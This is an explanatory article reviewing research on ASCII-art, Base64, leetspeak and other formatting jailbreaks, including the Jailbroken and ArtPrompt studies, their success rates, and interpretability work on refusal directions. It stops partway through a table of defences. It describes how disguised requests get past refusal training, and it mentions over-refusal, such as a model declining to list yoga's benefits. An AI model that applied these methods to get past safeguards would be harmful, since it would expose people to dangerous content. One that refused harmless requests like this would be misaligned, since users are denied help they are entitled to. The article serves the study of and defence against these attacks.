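# ASCII-art and text-formatting jailbreaks: why refusal training misses them and why they spread

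## What is a chatbot trained to refuse, and what does a formatting trick change?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or an argument. ASCII-art and text-formatting jailbreaks change how the request looks but keep its meaning. The user might convert a sentence into Base64, the code that e-mail programs use for attachments, or use ASCII art to draw one word as a large picture made of keyboard characters. Chatbots have sometimes answered requests in these forms that they refused in plain English. The reason lies in how a chatbot learns to refuse.

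### The stages of training

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. The model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. In the process, it learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many unusual notations.

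Companies rarely disclose what they use at each stage. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how models learn to decline requests, found large differences between released chat models and could not trace the causes, because the makers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, however, published the complete recipe for a family of models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*.

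Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers and program code. The developers kept only English web pages and removed those with too many symbols or too few letters. That filter would presumably remove a page that was nearly all ASCII art, but not a page of ordinary prose with a drawing in the middle. More generally, *ASCIIBench* (2025), a test of how models handle such pictures, describes ASCII art as part of language models' pretraining data. After this stage, Olmo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on some long documents.

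The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They first show it prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then show it pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finally reward it for answers that meet a standard, such as correctly solving a math problem. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the number used in pretraining.

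Refusal training, also called safety fine-tuning, is a small part of fine-tuning. For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons step by step, three safety collections supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 fine-tuning prompts, or about 4%. The share that teaches refusal is smaller still, because the largest collection, WildJailbreak, also holds harmless requests that resemble attacks, as *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) notes. These help to prevent over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests. One open model is weak evidence about commercial models, whose developers may well spend more on safety, but it suggests the rough scale.

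Companies set the policies on what their chatbots should refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives help with crime, the creation of misinformation and the leaking of personal details as typical examples. Training does not always make a model follow the policy. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took thirteen scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, ranging from malware and hate speech to financial advice and political lobbying, and tested several models with questions about them, without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 41% on average. A jailbreak is only needed when a model refuses, so Wei and colleagues built their larger test set from 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had refused.

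Many services also use a safety classifier, a separate model that checks the user's messages or the chatbot's pending replies and blocks any it classifies as harmful. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a recent one. Because the classifier has its own training, a request has to get past two models, which may differ in how well they read it.

### Form, story and pressure

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt the model refuses, *P*, by submitting a modified prompt, *P′*. The modification can take several forms.

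Suppose developers have trained a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. One user tries role play, asking the chatbot to be a gossiping librarian who has read the book. This changes the story around the question. Another tries persuasion, claiming to be the novelist's editor with a deadline in an hour. This adds pressure to answer. A third uses a formatting trick, sending only "Who did it?" in Morse code. Anyone with a Morse table can turn the message back into the same three words, so only the written form has changed.

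Jailbreaks in circulation often combine several techniques, as Shen and colleagues found when they collected prompts from forums, chat servers and websites. The best-known early example, DAN (short for "do anything now"), tells ChatGPT to play a character who is free of its rules. Some versions add pressure to the role-play by taking points from the character for every refusal.

Morse code and Base64 are encodings, which are rules for rewriting text in other symbols so that a reader can recover the original. The same rule works on any text, whether it is a recipe or a request for something dangerous. This makes an encoding a natural candidate for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that bypasses a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Confirming that an encoding is universal requires testing it on many kinds of request.

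### One word in three forms

The word "hello" is common enough that a typical tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has an entry for it. The model then receives a single token, which it can process easily because that token appeared very often in its pretraining data, among other greetings.

In Base64, the word *hello* is `aGVsbG8=`. Computers store letters as numbers, and *h*, *e* and *l* are 104, 101 and 108. Base64 writes these three numbers as 24 binary digits, splits them into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters, which gives `aGVs`. The remaining two letters give `bG8`, and the equals sign fills the empty place at the end. A tokenizer is unlikely to have an entry for the whole string, so the model receives several short fragments, which differ between models. The fragments mean nothing individually, but they are in the right order and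 the encoding rule never changes, so a model that saw enough Base64 in pretraining can work out the message. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions in Base64 directly.

In ASCII art the word might look like this:

```
#  #  ####  #     #      ##
#  #  #     #     #     #  #
####  ###   #     #     #  #
#  #  #     #     #     #  #
#  #  ####  ####  ####   ##
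```

The picture contains 51 hash marks and some spaces, but none of the word's letters. Decoding the characters one by one doesn't reveal the word, because a hash mark stands only for itself. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write that people read such text by the arrangement of the characters rather than their meaning. The left upright of the *H*, for example, is visible only because five hash marks are stacked vertically.

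A language model receives the page as one long sequence rather than a grid, with the first row followed by a line break, then the second row, and so on. This puts 27 or 28 characters between each mark of the *H*'s upright and the next. Tokenizers also pack runs of spaces or hash marks into single tokens of uneven length, which makes it hard even to count along a row. In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) show a small drawing of a dog that becomes 13 tokens. They hypothesize that this arbitrary grouping destroys the vertical structure, which fits what models can and cannot do.

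In their test, a model sees a drawing as text and picks its subject from a short list. The leading models all beat the 25% that guessing would give. GPT-5 scored highest, but still far below the 98% that human volunteers scored. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) gave models the harder task of copying random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits from ASCII lettering. None of the models he tried, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got a single string entirely right. Both findings can be true because a rough impression of a shape is often enough to choose "dog" from a list, but the rest of a random string gives no clue to a letter that the model has misread. Models released since then may do better.

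### The chat window and the two rates

Most research on formatting tricks assumes a black-box setting, in which the attacker has only the chat window. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, the attacker cannot inspect the model's internal numbers or training data, change the developer's standing instructions, or edit earlier messages, but can reword a refused request and try again. Some other attacks need white-box access because they use the model's internals to compute which characters to add. Anyone with an account has black-box access, so an attack that works in that setting concerns more people.

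Researchers measure how well a jailbreak works by sending a model a set of harmful requests and counting two different outcomes. The non-refusal rate is the share of requests the model does not decline, whether or not the reply is harmful or useful. The attack success rate is the share that produces a harmful answer, as the study defines it. Readers who confuse the two rates can badly misjudge how well a jailbreak works.

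Jiang and colleagues report both a non-refusal rate and an attack success rate. They call the non-refusal rate the "Helpful Rate" and measure it by searching the replies for stock phrases of refusal. For the attack success rate, they had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful) and counted only the fives. One of their comparison attacks, DeepInception, places the request inside nested stories. Against GPT-4, it had a non-refusal rate of 100% but an attack success rate of 0%, and the average grade was 1.3.

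The attack success rate can also be higher than the non-refusal rate. For another comparison attack, tested on GPT-3.5, the same study reports a non-refusal rate of 30% and an attack success rate of 54%. Both rates depend on how replies are classified, and the phrase search probably counted some replies as refusals because they contained an apology or a warning, while the GPT-4 grader rated the same replies extremely harmful.

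Studies also define success differently. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic response as a success, whether or not it is accurate. They use a third category, "unclear", when the model misunderstood the question, which matters with garbled or encoded text. Shen and colleagues are stricter. They count a reply as a failed attack if it explains what a dangerous thing is but omits the specific steps the question asked for. A success rate of 50% in one paper may therefore describe a more dangerous attack than 70% in another.

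### Early history

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and according to Shen and colleagues, people began sharing jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord almost at once. The earliest DAN-family prompt in their collection dates from 8 January 2023. These first jailbreaks relied mainly on role play. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues brought encodings into the research literature by testing Base64 and other disguises. They proposed that refusal training fails either because a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, or because the prompt takes a form that the model understands but its refusal training never covered. In February 2024, Jiang and colleagues published the ASCII-art attack, which drew harmful answers from five well-known models even though they could barely read the pictures.

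## Why does refusal training fail on text in unusual forms?

The best-known explanation still comes from Wei and colleagues, who in 2023 traced jailbreaks to two flaws in how companies train chatbots. The first, "competing objectives", is a clash between following instructions and refusing. The second, "mismatched generalisation", occurs when a model understands a form of text that its refusal training never covered, and their main example is Base64. Their test results are out of date because the models are from spring 2023, but researchers still use the two categories.

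### The two flaws

Wei and colleagues reason that GPT-4 learned Base64 from its pretraining data, but that the much smaller set of refusal training data probably contained nothing as unusual as a Base64 request. The model has been trained to follow instructions but has had no examples of refusing a request in this form, so it may answer.

A shortage of Base64 examples in refusal training doesn't fully explain the failure. Developers presumably used little Base64 when they taught their models to follow instructions, either, yet GPT-4 followed instructions in Base64. Following instructions must carry over to new forms more easily than refusing does. Wei and colleagues report this difference but don't explain it.

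Competing objectives arise when a prompt forces a model to choose between goals that usually agree. In one family of attacks, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. Pretraining then makes a refusal less likely, because in ordinary documents people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely go on to decline. Another family of attacks sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

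Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what the instructions demanded. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests when told to start with the agreeable opening, but to only 6% when told to start with "Hello!". It gave harmful answers to 25% of requests under the style rules and to none when those rules were reversed. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, since the altered versions did little or nothing.

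### The 2023 tests

The full study tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. One was a control that sent the request unchanged, and several others were deliberately weakened versions, like the "Hello!" one. The researchers tested every method on the same 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's safety tests, so the developers had already used requests like these to look for weaknesses. The researchers also asked a harmless question, whose answer was "a unicorn", to check whether a model could still answer under each method. They labelled all 2,970 replies by hand because many were in code or contained decoding errors.

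For plain requests and for Base64, the replies to the 32 harmful requests divided as follows:

| Model | Form of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain English | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain English | 3% | 97% | 0% |
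| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-4's 34% represents only 11 requests and Claude's 38% only 12, but the increase over plain English is still too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4 refused about two-thirds of the Base64 requests, so its refusal training partly generalised to Base64. In these results, refusal became less reliable as the text became stranger, without the sharp border between refusals and answers that the term "mismatched generalisation" may suggest.

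The figures of 34% and 38% come from a test in which the user also asked for the reply in Base64. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9–16% of requests, depending on the text around the encoded request, and Claude v1.3 to 0–3%. Disguising the request alone was therefore much less effective, and it had almost no effect on Claude. Wei and colleagues conclude that the opening of the model's reply influences whether it goes on to refuse.

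Leetspeak swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols, so *hello* becomes *h3ll0*. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of leetspeak requests and Claude v1.3 to none, because leetspeak is so close to English that refusal training mostly still worked on it. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns *hello* into *uryyb*. The models could seldom read it, and GPT-4's replies were unclear 62% of the time and Claude's 91%. Unlike ROT13, Base64 was readable to the models, but it looked nothing like the examples from which they had learned to refuse.

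No single formatting trick came close to being a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods combined several simple ones, and the best of these drew harmful answers to 94% of requests from GPT-4 and 84% from Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues then tested the top three methods on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The best results were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude, so the methods were not merely tailored to the original 32 requests. They tested plain Base64 only on those 32.

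### Why a more capable model can have a new weakness

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers to Base64 requests because it generally couldn't read Base64. It usually replied that it could not understand the message, and it also failed on the harmless unicorn question. GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable to an attack that didn't work on the older model. Testing only GPT-3.5 Turbo would not have revealed this vulnerability.

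Greater ability didn't make models more vulnerable to every jailbreak. With the most effective role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of requests and GPT-4 to 75%. The two models differed in their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ability. Still, a new model may resist an old jailbreak better than its predecessor did and be vulnerable to one that its predecessor couldn't read.

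Some recent evidence fits this pattern. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested Base64 on several small open models, whose internals anyone can download. The researchers dropped Llama-3.1-8B from the test because it could not decode Base64. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave replies above the researchers' harm threshold to 21% and 18% of requests, respectively. None of the models could decode ROT13, so the researchers reported no results for it.

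Wei and colleagues use these findings to argue that larger models and more data won't solve the problem by themselves. Competing objectives come from what developers reward. OpenAI's published recipe for InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, rewards a model for answers that people prefer, penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier version, and also trains it to keep predicting ordinary text well. Safety therefore trades off against the other goals even during safety training, and a bigger model trained this way has the same trade-off. Mismatched generalisation may even get worse as models grow, because refusal training has to cover each new notation that a model learns. GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13, but Wei and colleagues guessed that its successor might.

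"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes "safety-capability parity", the principle that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, if a simpler safety classifier screens requests to GPT-4 but can't decode Base64, it can't read an encoded request that GPT-4 can. Human reviewers have the same problem without decoding tools.

Some form of parity between a safeguard's capability and the model's is probably necessary, but GPT-4's results show that it isn't enough. GPT-4 acted as its own safeguard, so the two were equally capable, yet it still answered a third of the encoded requests. A safeguard also has to learn to apply its ability to unusual text.

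### Testing the account where the training data is known

Wei and colleagues could not see OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data, which they acknowledge limited them to "indirect confirmation". Their reasoning is somewhat circular, because they explain the harmful answers by saying that refusal training lacked Base64, and their main evidence for that is the harmful answers. The developers may have included some encoded requests, but too few, or the models may have decoded the messages too roughly to detect that they were harmful.

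Claude v1.3 offers a partial check, because some evidence suggests that Anthropic trained it specifically against harmful role play. Of four role-play prompts taken from a popular jailbreak website, three drew no harmful answers from Claude, and the fourth drew them 9% of the time. Three of the same four drew harmful answers from GPT-4 at least 50% of the time. Claude even refused the unicorn question inside a role-play prompt. The training seems to have worked on role play, to the point of over-refusal, but left Claude about as vulnerable to Base64 as GPT-4 was.

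A stronger test needs a model whose training data the researchers control. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) invented a small artificial language in which each input pairs a task with material to perform it on. The pairing determines whether an input is safe, just as "design" is fine with "bicycle" but not with "weapon". The researchers first trained a small language model to carry out the tasks, then trained it to output a blank symbol, the equivalent of a refusal, whenever the pairing was unsafe.

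To imitate mismatched generalisation, Jain and colleagues gave some tasks two names and used only one in refusal training. The model had learned that both names meant the same operation. Like Base64, the unused name was a familiar way to make a request that refusal training had never covered.

They then looked at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes an input. Refusal training had pushed the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters. For any new input *x* with activations *a(x)*, the researchers compared its distance from the centre of each cluster:

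τ(*x*) = ‖*a(x)* − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖*a(x)* − μ_safe‖

A positive result means the input is closer to the safe cluster. When an attack with an unused task name succeeded, the model's activations were close to those for safe inputs, and it carried out the task as it would a safe one.

This experiment also suggests why following instructions carries over to new forms more easily than refusing does. Refusal training made only a small adjustment to the model, which strongly affected unsafe inputs like those in the training data and hardly affected anything else. The model still carried out the task by default, including on unsafe inputs that didn't trigger the adjustment. If refusal training works the same way in a chatbot, that would explain why the chatbot needs no special training to answer a Base64 request but does need some to refuse one.

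The researchers used an artificial language, which is much simpler than English, and examined only successful attacks. But they found similar safe and unsafe clusters in two Llama chat models, so at least that part of the result extends to real chatbots.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) refines these categories by sorting jailbreaks by the region of training data they exploit. Mismatched generalisation involves parts of the pretraining data that alignment training, which includes refusal training, never covered. Competing objectives involve the overlap between helpful and harmful answers. The paper adds a third category, lack of robustness, for regions that refusal training covered with too few examples, so that a small change to a request can change the outcome. A fourth category holds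 attacks that mix several types. The scheme is conceptual and comes with no new experiment. Lack of robustness is a better category for something like leetspeak, which is hardly a foreign notation and may be a form of English that refusal training covered thinly.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the most direct recent claim to have confirmed the theory of mismatched generalisation, but the claim is weaker than it looks. Shida, Imai and Kansa, who work at a security company, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety before it answers. They report that individual techniques succeeded 14.3% of the time and a combination 71.4%. They think the model had learned to resist each technique but not the techniques together, as the theory would predict.

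Shida and colleagues wrote 70 test requests in seven categories of harm and define the success rate as a share of replies. But the rates they report, 14.3% and 71.4%, apparently describe shares of categories, since they match one in seven and five in seven and the results table counts successful categories. The table gives a result for only one technique on its own. They propose that combining techniques overloads the model's reasoning, but they did not measure this, and competing objectives could explain the rise in success equally well. None of the combined techniques was an encoding, so the study provides little evidence about unusual text forms.

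### Does a disguised request register as harmful?

Jain and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of a disguised input can resemble that of a safe one. This could be because the model doesn't detect that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but answers anyway, since the detection doesn't lead to a refusal. In the second case, developers could connect the existing warning signal to refusal, but in the first they would have to create one.

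Researchers look for such signals in the activations of open models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a simple method. They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, *r*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. In each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found one such direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

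Later studies show that the "refusal signal" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals made because the model lacks some ability. Still, adding any of these directions had a similar effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. A review of the field in *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found whole families of directions that can control refusal.

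It also can't show whether a request registers as harmful. Several studies, including *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that the activations of jailbreak prompts resemble those of harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that those studies measured activations at the very end of the prompt, where they mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A jailbreak prompt and a harmless request may look alike there only because the model is about to answer both, not because it represents both as harmless.

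Zhao and colleagues separated the signals for harmfulness and refusal in the three small models they tested. At the last token of the user's message, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the message, and at the last of these, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

To confirm that these were different, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom, could cause harm. The models were told to reply "Certainly" or "No", and they normally said "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. The harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made its response sound like a refusal.

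After separating the harm signal from the refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks work in more than one way. Some persuasive prompts lowered the harm signal, so the model represented the request as harmless. Prompt templates and computed strings of extra characters mainly lowered the refusal signal. In some of these cases the harm signal stayed high, so a model can evidently detect harm and still answer. However, the researchers did not test encodings.

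*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on formatting tricks. It measured the harm and refusal signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. In role-play prompts, the harm signal was present but the refusal signal was weak. Requests rewritten as program code, a disguise similar to an encoding, weakened both signals, and the model's activations just before it began to reply were close to those for harmless prompts.

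Chua and colleagues kept measuring while the model wrote its answer. The harm signal returned strongly for role play and moderately for code, but by then the model had already started answering. Their third kind of jailbreak, which rewords the request, is harder to explain. It lowered the harm signal and raised the refusal signal, yet the model still answered, so the refusal signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

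These measurements covered program code but not Base64 or ASCII art, so they are only indirect evidence about those forms. Code also changes more than the spelling of a request, since it turns a question into a programming task. Competing objectives may therefore also play a role, because the goal of completing the program may conflict with the goal of refusing.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of a format that interferes with refusal. They rewrote multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge as open questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for items it usually refused in open form. The difference came from the instruction to answer with a letter. On open questions, the refusal signal built up gradually through the model's layers,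 but on multiple-choice questions the model settled on a letter about halfway through and the signal never formed.

To test cause and effect, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the components that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability that the model would begin a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off randomly chosen components did almost nothing. This supports the idea that picking a letter competes with refusing, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained because the model still nearly always picked a letter. The result was also weaker in Qwen3-8B, the other model they tested. They did not measure a separate harm signal, so it is unclear whether the models registered these questions as harmful.

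The most useful evidence on true encodings comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which tested detectors that read a model's activations for signs that a user wants help with biological harm. The researchers disguised messages with five ciphers that rarely occur in pretraining data, including one that swaps letters according to a shuffled alphabet. After they trained the model to read each cipher, the detectors became much more accurate without being retrained, scoring between 96% and 99% on a measure where guessing would give 50%.

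This suggests that once a model can read an encoding well, its activations contain the harmful meaning, but its own refusal training may not make use of it. GPT-4 could read Base64 in 2023, and it refused most encoded requests, but far from all.

The most likely explanation for Base64 is that the model detects a harmful request only weakly at first, and more clearly as it writes its reply. That would explain why GPT-4 gave so many more harmful answers when it also replied in Base64, since a reply in plain English soon contains familiar words that can trigger a trained refusal. It would also fit the harm signal that Chua and colleagues saw return partway through an answer. But this explanation combines results from a 2023 commercial model with measurements on much smaller open models, and it may not hold for today's largest models. If it does, a harm check run only on the prompt will come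 too early to catch some encoded requests.

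## What did the ASCII-art study test, and what did it find?

Jiang and colleagues presented their attack, ArtPrompt, at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The attack takes a harmful request in plain English and replaces its most telling word with a drawing of that word made from keyboard characters. The researchers first measured how well models could read drawn letters, then how often the models gave harmful answers to the altered requests. The models could barely read the drawings but still answered many of the requests.

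### The reading test

The researchers made two sets of pictures. The first shows each of 36 letters and digits in 234 typefaces, for a total of 8,424 single characters. The second contains 8,000 short strings in ten typefaces; four-fifths have two characters and the rest have three or four. The model had to name what each picture showed. The researchers told it whether to expect a letter or a digit, so random guessing would score about 6% on the single characters.

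Jiang and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Exact accuracy is the share of pictures that the model read entirely correctly. The average match ratio gives partial credit. For *N* pictures, it is:

AMR = (1/*N*) × Σ (characters matched ÷ characters in the string)

In the paper's example, a picture shows *a7c* and the model answers *a1c*. Two of the three characters match, so the answer scores 66.66% for the average match ratio but zero for exact accuracy.

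GPT-4 did best, with an exact accuracy of 25.19% on single characters and 3.26% on strings. Those figures are for the best of three GPT-4 versions, and a later version identified none of the strings correctly. GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude 2 identified between 10% and 14% of single characters. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model identified 1%, which is worse than guessing. Apart from GPT-4, every model identified less than 1% of the strings.

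The partial scores are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 matched 54% of the characters in the strings, while GPT-4 matched under a fifth. But GPT-3.5 got almost no string completely right and read few single characters correctly. If it had read each character independently with 54% accuracy, it would have got about 29% of the two-character strings right. The partial-score formula doesn't penalize extra characters, so long answers may have matched some by luck. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and exact accuracy is the safer measure.

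Giving the models solved examples, or asking them to reason step by step, helped only slightly. Jiang and colleagues blame training data in which only the meaning of the words matters. Chong, who ran a similar test two years later, doubts that models have seen too little ASCII art, since it is common on forums and in software documentation. He suspects the causes are tokenization and a lack of training on this task.

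### The attack test

For the main attack test, Jiang and colleagues took 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. They sent each request to five models in plain English, then with a word drawn as ASCII art in one typeface, and then with the word drawn in several typefaces. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4 graded the model's response a five, the highest score for harm.

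| Model | Single characters read | Success, plain request | Success, one typeface | Success, several typefaces | Non-refusal, several typefaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.50% | 0% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00% | 6% | 60% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 2 | 11.16% | 0% | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 25.19% | 0% | 16% | 32% | 98% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.01% | 0% | 14% | 20% | 68% |
| Average | 12.77% | 1% | 36% | 52% | 84% |

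When given the plain requests without the attack, Gemini gave three extremely harmful answers and the other four models gave none. Nearly all the harmful answers in the other columns are therefore due to the attack.

GPT-4 has the widest gap between the two rates. With several typefaces, it declined only one of 50 requests, but just 16 of its replies got a five. Its average grade was 3.38, so the other 34 replies must have averaged about 2.6. Some were probably vague, or answered a different question because the model had misread the hidden word. Others may have been harmful but not extreme. The 98% rate therefore greatly overstates how often the attack produced dangerous material, and the 32% rate may leave out some replies that would have helped a criminal.

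Jiang and colleagues also ran four existing attacks on the same requests, with average success rates of 14% to 28%, compared with ArtPrompt's 52%. The comparison favours ArtPrompt because two of the other attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, use a model's internals to compute their text. The researchers could not do that with the commercial models, so they reused text computed on open ones. On Llama 2, where AutoDAN could work as designed, it succeeded 36% of the time and ArtPrompt 20%. With only one typeface, ArtPrompt also did worse on GPT-4 than PAIR, an attack that rewords a request after each reply.

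A second test used 110 questions from another collection, ten in each of 11 prohibited categories. Jiang and colleagues report average harm grades for these rather than success rates, and they found unsafe replies in all 11 categories. This is some evidence that ArtPrompt was a universal jailbreak for the models of its time, although it worked much better on some models than on others.

### How can a model answer a question it can't read?

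Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models worked out the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. In "How long should I boil an ▢ if I like a runny yolk?", for example, the missing word is clearly "egg", and language models are very good at filling such gaps. Each request in the main test was missing only one word, so the models often had plenty of context.

This explains how a model could answer but not why it didn't refuse. A model that has guessed the word has enough information to recognise that the request is harmful. The paper's explanation is that refusal training taught the models to react to sensitive words in their usual spelling, which the drawing does not contain. This is a version of mismatched generalisation, but the study did not check it by looking inside the models. Competing objectives may also have played a part, because working out the drawn word is a small task in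 itself.

The models could probably also read the attack's drawings better than those in the reading test. GPT-4's 25% is an average over 234 typefaces, some much harder than others. For the attack, the researchers apparently relied on a few that all the models read comparatively well. In the one full reply printed in the paper, GPT-4 names the hidden word correctly, though the surrounding sentence would have made it easy to guess.

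Another experiment helps show whether the models read the word or guessed it from context. When Jiang and colleagues switched to typefaces that all the models read poorly, the average success rate fell from 52% to 38% with several typefaces, and from 36% to 24% with one. A less legible arrangement of the characters reduced the rates further, to 31% and 20% respectively. The models probably combined a rough reading of the picture with a guess from the sentence. Legibility would have made no difference if they had relied only on context, and the attack should have almost stopped working if they had needed to read the word.

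The study had no control that made the same requests with a plain gap in place of the ASCII art, so nobody can say how much of the 52% depended on the art and how much merely on the absence of a sensitive word.

The comparison between models doesn't settle the question either. Among the four models other than GPT-4, those that read ASCII art better gave more harmful answers, which would make sense if a model has to understand a request before it can answer it. GPT-4 was by far the best at reading the art, but the attack had its second-lowest success rate against it. GPT-4's safety training may have been better, and five models from four companies are too few to separate the effects of reading ability and safety training.

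### Teaching a model to read the pictures

If poor reading caused the weakness, a model that learned to read ASCII art should become safer. Jiang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single-character pictures and measuring its accuracy on the other 40%, which rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. When they repeated the one-typeface attack, the share of replies with the top harm grade fell from 72% to 64%.

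In a test of 50 requests, that is a fall from 36 to 32. Even in the most favourable case, where only four requests changed outcome and all four improved, the result could easily be chance, because four coin tosses all land the same way up one time in eight. If other requests changed in both directions, the evidence is weaker still. The number of replies with the second-highest grade rose from four to five, which cancels a little of the improvement.

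Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to name ASCII-art characters. It became seven times as accurate but gave almost as many harmful answers as before, which suggests that failing to recognize the characters was not the main reason it answered. The training included no examples of refusing a request that contained them. The researchers still conclude that training on ASCII art could reduce the vulnerability, and that it might do more if developers included ASCII art in pretraining and safety training.

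Even that conclusion is uncertain, for two reasons. First, earlier work that Jiang and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so better reading may have helped while the fine-tuning itself did harm. Second, the 71.54% may overstate what the model learned. Each typeface draws all its letters in one style, so a model that has studied most of a typeface can read the rest more easily. Jia and colleagues also warn that a model trained on machine-made lettering may learn the patterns of the program that drew it rather than how to recognize shapes.

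Jia and colleagues' own results with drawings by human artists support the warning. Fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on such drawings and their correct names did not improve its score on a four-choice test, which went from 28% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The score reached 36% only when they added written explanations of what each part of a drawing showed. They think that even the model trained with explanations mostly memorised fragments and recombined them.

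### Three defences

Jiang and colleagues tested ArtPrompt against three defences that other researchers had proposed for jailbreaks in general.

The first is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds too hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is usually defined as:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. The researchers calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an old, small model, and set the limit at 175.57, the highest value of any plain test request.

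The second defence, paraphrasing, has GPT-3.5 rewrite each message before the target model receives it. The third, retokenization, cuts the text into different and generally smaller tokens, in order to break up attacks that depend on an exact sequence. With several typefaces, the success rates were:

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
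| None | 78% | 76% | 52% | 32% | 20% | 52% |
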